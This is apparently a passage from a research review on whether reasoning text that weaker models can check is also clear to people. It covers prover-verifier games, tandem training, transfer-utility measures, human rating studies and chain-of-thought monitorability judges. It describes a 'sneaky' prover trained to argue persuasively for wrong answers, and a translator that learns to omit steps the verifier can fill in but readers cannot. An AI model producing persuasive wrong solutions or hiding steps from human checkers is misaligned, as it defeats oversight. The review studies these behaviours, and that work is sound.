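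Kim and Lee built such a system by first training a solver, Llama 2 7B, to get the right answer and then freezing it. A second copy of Llama 2 7B, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's working as a clear step-by-step solution. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. In its sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier was Qwen2 1.5B. Training ran for eight rounds on 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K.

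This required a new definition of completeness. Under Kirchner and colleagues' definition, a prover that gets a problem wrong is not fully checkable, even if the mistake is obvious. Kim and Lee ask only that the verifier accept every solution whose answer is correct. They prove a similar theorem for their game: at an equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and its solutions are complete and sound in this sense.

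| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8 percent of the test problems, so accuracy barely changed. But the system needs more computing because it has to write every solution twice.

The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the translator's advantage. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game differed from the original in several ways, including the models, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. It also gave the prover no space to reason before writing. They say this could be another main cause of the prover's low accuracy. If so, letting it reason privately first might recover much of the lost accuracy without a separate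 translator.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translated solutions. They report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples suggests this isn't always an improvement. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the translator worked out 126 for today, added 42 and got 168. After eight rounds of training, it listed 42 and 126 and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

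The sneaky translator's final version was almost the same but gave the answer as 126. Someone comparing the two would have to remember that the question asked for a total and do the addition. The translator's instructions told it to explain every step, but the verifier could perhaps add 42 and 126 by itself, so the translator would have no reason to keep that step. A person can easily do this addition, but the translator could also leave out a harder step if the verifier could work it out and the reader couldn't.

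The translator's explanation may also differ from the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, which is a much weaker requirement than reflecting how the solver reached it. Keeping the answer is enough for a reader who wants to check it, but not for one who wants to predict the solver's next answer.

### Later tests with people

Nobody seems to have repeated the test in which people check a model's solutions before and after it is trained against a weaker verifier. Kim and Lee repeated the training but didn't have people check the solutions. Other studies have tested people, but didn't train a model this way.

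*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in subject and also used GSM8K. Each of the 125 participants saw ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each solution was correct, and pointed out the faulty step if it wasn't. All four formats presented the same reasoning.

| Format | Accuracy | Average time |
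|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Text with coloured highlights, shown one step at a time | 80.6% | About 60 s |
| Simple code, run line by line | 82.5% | About 60 s |
| Diagram linking each quantity to the next | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

Changing the layout thus helped people find mistakes without retraining the model that wrote the solutions. However, the researchers drew the solutions from a pool in which nine out of ten contained a deliberately inserted error, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would accept correct solutions, which checking also requires. Zhou and colleagues also limited the solutions to four to seven steps, and a diagram of a long proof might be no easier to follow than the text.

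Zhu and colleagues studied whether ordinary training makes mistakes easier to catch, but apart from the small student study, their raters were models. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the working. They then showed raters the working, measured the share of correct verdicts in each group, and averaged the four shares. Because each group counts equally, a rater can't score well by accepting every answer from a model that is usually right.

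On this measure, more accurate models tended to do worse, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Training on preferences between answers seems to contribute to this. Before this training, showing raters the working of one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, exposed 72 percent of the wrong GSM8K answers that raters had accepted without it, compared with 60 percent afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

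Rewriting GSM8K solutions in simpler language also made the raters worse at judging them, for all three models tested. The raters improved when the rewriting model first compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where the attempts disagreed.

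## Is text that is clear to another model also clear to people?

Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover using a small verifier model in place of human readers, and people could check the trained prover's solutions as easily as the starting model's. A developer who relies on such a verifier assumes that whatever makes a text easier for a weaker model also makes it easier for people.

Text that is clear to a weak model may not be clear to a person, because the two have different weaknesses. A small model may recognise the names of hundreds of drugs and still get 17 × 24 wrong, while a pupil with a calculator can do the multiplication but won't know most of the names. A person may also get bored halfway through a long solution, which a model doesn't. Writing for a weak model can still help people, since the writer has to spell out any step the model can't fill in.

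Like any simulated reader, a proxy has to rank texts as people would, even after a model has been trained to write for that proxy.

### Letting a weak model write every other word

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, make a strong model write its solutions together with a weak one. They call the strong model the senior and the weak one the junior, and count a solution as intelligible if the junior can take over at random points without ruining it. Training works like this:

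1. Both models get the same problem and work on one shared solution.
2. Before each new word, a coin toss decides which model writes it.
3. A program checks the final answer. If it is right, training makes the senior more likely to write that solution. If it is wrong, the program discards the solution.

The weaker model, the junior, stays the same throughout training, and the stronger model, the senior, writes alone afterwards. West and colleagues illustrate the aim with a proof that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. The senior might start by defining a generating function, an advanced technique that would leave the junior unable to continue the proof. The junior is more likely to be able to continue if the senior starts by checking the case n = 1.

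In the main experiment, the senior was a version of Llama 2 7B trained on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. It had learned their odd notation, which repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets. The junior was the ordinary chat version of the same model, which doesn't use the brackets.

| | Solutions with the brackets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Senior before training | 99% | 39% |
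| Senior after 20 training updates | 0% | 33% |
| Junior | None | 24% |

When the senior trained in the same way on solutions it had written alone, it kept using the brackets 99 percent of the time, so the junior's involvement caused the change. The loss of accuracy probably came more from the simple training method, since training on solutions the senior had written alone also lowered accuracy, from 40 to 34 percent. West and colleagues avoided most of the loss by also training on wrong solutions and giving the junior's words less weight.

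No one read these solutions. A program counted the brackets, which a person could easily ignore. The senior may also have learned partly by imitating the junior, which had written about half the words in each rewarded solution. Imitation probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the brackets also disappeared when the junior's words counted for less.

Handing over at every word is also a weak test of understanding. Given "Betty needs 100 − 50 − 30 − 15 =", the junior can write 5 without knowing why those numbers are being subtracted. The method allows handing over at every sentence or step instead, which would be a stronger test.

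Other runs used a junior that worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior still received questions in English, but within 50 to 80 updates it was answering in the junior's language. A solution in Serbian is useless to the English speaker who asked the question, even if the junior can follow it. Tandem training thus adapts text to a particular partner, and it helps people only as far as that partner resembles them.

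### Finishing a problem from part of a trace

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests existing text without training anything. A weak model receives the opening of a strong model's reasoning trace and tries to finish the problem. The test repeats with longer openings until the weak model has the whole trace. The weak model's average accuracy over these attempts is the trace's transfer utility.

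Suppose weak models solve 30 percent of problems after reading the first quarter of each of one model's traces, 50 percent after half, 70 percent after three quarters and 90 percent after the whole trace. The average is 60 percent. If another model's traces don't include the important steps until the end, the figures might be 10, 10, 10 and 90 percent, for an average of 30 percent.

The study covers 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers used only problems that all 12 models had solved, to keep wrong traces out of the comparison.

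| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
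| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and concludes that the most capable models tend to write traces that help weak models least. There are large exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1, which ranked fourth in accuracy and third in transfer utility.

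The ranks in the table give a correlation of only about −0.17, so the published figure presumably comes from a more detailed calculation, perhaps one that treats each subject separately. Without the two GPT-OSS models, the correlation is slightly positive (0.27). The published error range, from −0.42 to −0.36, looks much too narrow for a sample of 12 models. The GPT-OSS traces clearly help weak models little considering how accurate those traces are, but this is little evidence for a general rule.

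Longer traces tended to be more useful to the weak models, with a correlation of 0.68. The ranking stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length doesn't explain everything. It also stayed similar when they cut each trace off before the right answer first appeared, so the weak models weren't just copying the answer.

The choice of weak model made little difference. Rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B had a correlation of 0.90, and rankings from OLMo 3 7B, a somewhat stronger model, correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to help small models, but it is weak evidence about people, because models often agree with each other much more than they agree with people, as they did on exam difficulty. The study had no human readers, which it lists as a limitation.

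Text that helps a model with one task doesn't always help the same model with another. The researchers also had weak models judge whether traces were correct. In mathematics, when Phi-3-Mini called a trace wrong, it was right more often if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90 when the researchers had inserted the errors). For the science questions, this correlation disappeared after adjusting for length. The researchers suggest that a weak model can recheck arithmetic but can't recheck a scientific fact it never learned. Many people would also be unable to check facts they never learned, though these would be different facts.

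Training on preferences doesn't seem to encourage useful traces either. Two models trained to predict which answers people prefer gave scores that were almost unrelated to transfer utility.

### What people think of reasoning traces

Two studies asked both people and models about the same kinds of text, and they point in opposite directions.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. They used four kinds of training text: DeepSeek-R1's traces, GPT-4o mini's summaries of those traces, GPT-4o mini's explanations of them, and correct reasoning steps generated by a program. They then had 100 people rate five examples, with 25 people for each kind of text.

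| Text | "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" (1 to 5) | Mental demand | Value as training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.46 | 4.65 | Best for three of the four models |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 | Usually in between |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 2.92 | Usually in between |
| Program's steps | 4.84 | 2.31 | Among the worst |

People thus found the best training text the hardest to follow, and the text they found easiest was among the worst for training. This doesn't directly refute the proxy assumption, because learning from thousands of traces is a different task from using one to solve a problem. A model might benefit from R1's false starts by learning how to recover from mistakes, while someone who only wants the answer has to read past them. Bhambri and colleagues collected ratings rather than quiz scores, so we don't know which text people would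 have learned most from.

R1 also ranked third for transfer utility, so its traces are useful to weak models in two ways. But Bhambri and colleagues compared R1's traces with tidier accounts of the same reasoning, not with other models' traces, so people might find a GPT-OSS trace even harder to understand.

Some evidence suggests that text that is clear to another model is also clear to people. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave five models one another's reasoning traces for medical calculations, after another model had removed any stated answers. Pairs of models reached the same answer about 25 percent of the time without a trace and 66 percent of the time with the best shared traces, though the answer they agreed on was sometimes wrong. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated traces from four sources.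 They gave higher clarity ratings to the sources whose traces had produced more agreement, and rated GPT-OSS-20B's traces significantly less clear than DAPO-Qwen-32B's.

This finding comes closest to directly supporting the proxy assumption. A trace that spells out every decision leaves less for each reader to guess, which could explain why it both produces agreement and seems clear. But four sources are very few, and Pal and colleagues advise caution. The raters often lacked the medical expertise to do the calculations, so the study couldn't test their comprehension. The link was also weaker for accuracy than for agreement. The five models got 39 percent of answers right with GPT-OSS-20B's traces and 38 percent with DAPO's, although people found DAPO's much clearer.

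Models may also use parts of a trace that mean nothing to people. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and recorded which later sentences changed. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

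In one trace about a runner's sprints, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," which most readers would treat as filler. Without it, the model no longer went on to write that each sprint was 60 metres. The sentence may have affected only the order of what the model wrote. Levy and colleagues tested models continuing their own traces, not weaker models reading them. Still, if a weak model responds to similar cues, it could do better with a text for reasons that don't help people.

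### Asking a model whether people could follow a trace

A model can also judge a reasoning trace on people's behalf. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. They scored only traces that had led to a correct answer on a hard problem.

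All five models tested scored very high on legibility. Qwen3 235B scored lowest, at 97 percent of the maximum, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99 percent. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Qwen3's score dropped to 94 percent and R1's to 98 percent.

Emmons and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. They took a good solution to one chemistry problem, damaged it by hand in several stages, and adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched their own. They then damaged many other traces automatically, for instance by encoding the text, replacing words with nonsense or deleting an important step, and the scores fell as expected. These checks show that the judge can recognise gibberish and large gaps, but not whether it can tell a clear trace from a slightly confusing one. No group of readers rated the same traces.

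R1's 99 percent and the 3.46 out of 5 that people gave its traces in Bhambri and colleagues' study may both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the problems and the rating criteria were different. The judge's instructions allow long traces and wrong turns as long as each part makes sense, whereas people rated whether they got confused along the way. A 5,000-word trace made up of plain English sentences could get a high score from the judge and a low one from people.

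The coverage score is more vulnerable to the curse of knowledge because, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge, the judge's own abilities implicitly determine which steps a trace can skip and still get full marks.

Model judges have also given R1 much worse scores. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had GPT-4o rate R1's traces on 100 difficult science questions, and many seemed to contain gibberish. The blogger nostalgebraist suspected a fault at the company running the model and repeated the experiment with a different one, as *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes:

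| | Jose's provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |

The second provider's version also got more answers right, which suggests that the first provider set the model up badly. Nostalgebraist looked through the new traces and found none that were really illegible. Jose accepted that the original results were contaminated, and added that the judge may have scored some reasoning poorly when it was legible but hard to follow. A developer who saw only the scores could not tell whether a trace was gibberish or just hard to follow.

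### Larger models predict reading times less well

Research on reading speed suggests that the best available model is not the best proxy for a human reader. People read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers use a language model to calculate each word's surprisal (how unexpected it is, in bits) and test how much this improves predictions of reading times based on simpler features such as word length.

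Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, tested how well a word's surprisal, or how unlikely the word is according to a model, predicts how long people take to read it. They used 17 models from three families, the largest with 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time, and from the eye movements of ten people who read newspaper editorials. In all three families, the predictions got steadily worse as the models got larger.

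The larger models underestimated how long people spend reading nouns, adjectives and especially names. They were trained on so much text that they can predict rare names that surprise most readers. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh found that most models fit human reading times best after training on about two billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models train on. Further training makes a model's expectations less like an ordinary reader's, which resembles the curse of knowledge.

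Limiting how much of the preceding text a model sees can also make its predictions match human reading more closely. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) made models predict each word from only the word before it. This improved the fit to English readers' eye movements by about a third for the largest version of GPT-2 and about a tenth for the smallest. Most models also fit Japanese readers better this way.

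Michaelov and Levy (2026) explain this by the speed of reading in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. Readers' eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, before the brain has fully worked out how the preceding words fit together. The time spent on a word must therefore depend largely on simple expectations, such as how common the word is and how often it follows the one before. In their data, these two statistics matched reading times better than statistics on longer sequences did.

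However, giving a model a human-like limitation doesn't always make its predictions more human. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes models whose memory for earlier words faded roughly as a person's does. They became better at language but worse at predicting how long people take to read.

### Why larger models can still be better at rating clarity

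Larger models came closer to people's ratings in the study of film recommendations, which seems to contradict the research on reading times. Both findings can hold, partly because the two tasks use a model differently. Surprisal reflects what the model itself expects, so extra knowledge makes it a worse predictor of people's reading times. To rate clarity, the model has to judge what somebody else would think, and extra knowledge can help with that. A doctor reads "cerebrovascular" without slowing down but may know that many patients will stumble over it. Larger models are probably also better at following rating instructions.

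The human measurements also differ. Reading times record what happens within a fraction of a second, while people rate a text after they have finished it and thought about it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can extract a prediction from any of them. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) found that predictions from the early layers best fit most quick measures of reading, while predictions from the late layers best fit several slower measures.

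One group of people read a set of stories by pressing a key to see each new word. Predictions from the earliest fifth of a model's layers improved the fit to their reading by 24 points on average, and those from the last fifth by 7. Another group read the same stories in a maze task, choosing which of two words could come next, which takes longer and is harder to do without following the sentence. For this group, the earliest layers improved the fit by 2 points and the last ones by 32. With the right layer, larger models predicted reading about as well as smaller ones or better.

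"Larger" also refers to different model sizes in the two lines of research. The largest model in Oh and Schuler's study was about half the size of the smallest model the film study recommended as a judge. Nobody seems to have tested the same models on reading times, clarity ratings and comprehension of the same texts.

The best proxy therefore depends on what a writer wants to know. A small model, or an early layer of a large one, is better for finding phrases that will slow readers down. The evidence favours a large model for predicting ratings. Neither has been shown to predict which missing step will stop a reader from following an explanation. A proxy for that purpose should lack the knowledge that the reader lacks, and a small model may still have it.

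### An experiment that would test a proxy directly

A direct test would give people and models the same explanations and the same problems. Suppose researchers collected four explanations of each of 40 topics, written by an ordinary model, a model trained only for correctness, a model trained against a weaker one, and a teacher. Readers would study one explanation of a topic and then solve a new problem without looking back. Other people would try the problem without an explanation, and models of several sizes would do both. For each explanation:

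gain = share who solve the problem with the explanation − share who solve it without

The main result would be how often the explanation that helps a proxy more also helps people more. Four explanations of a topic make six pairs, so 40 topics give 240 comparisons. Guessing would be right in half of them. Because both explanations in a pair cover the same topic, a proxy can't do well just by separating easy topics from hard ones.

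Researchers would need to choose the topics carefully, because an explanation can't help a model that can already solve every problem. This was the difficulty with Soós and colleagues' simulated readers. Invented material, such as the rules of a made-up card game, would give models and people a more equal start.

The experiment would also need many readers. If 60 percent of people can solve a problem after reading an explanation, the share who solve it in a group of 16 would typically differ from 60 percent by about 12 percentage points, and in a group of 100 by about 5. With 100 readers for each of the 160 explanations, and eight explanations per person, the study would need 2,000 people plus those who read no explanation. Google recruited more people than that for its trial of simplified text. Comparing the results from one half of the readers with those from the other half would show how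 well even a perfect proxy could predict readers' results.

A second stage would train a copy of the same model against each proxy, train another copy for just as long without a proxy, and test the resulting explanations on new readers. If training raised the proxy's gain by 20 points and people's by 5, a quarter of the improvement would have carried over to people. This stage matters because a proxy that does well on ordinary explanations could still reward strange ones that only training would produce, like the nonsense that Kirchner and colleagues' smallest verifier accepted. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their own scores for much the same reason.
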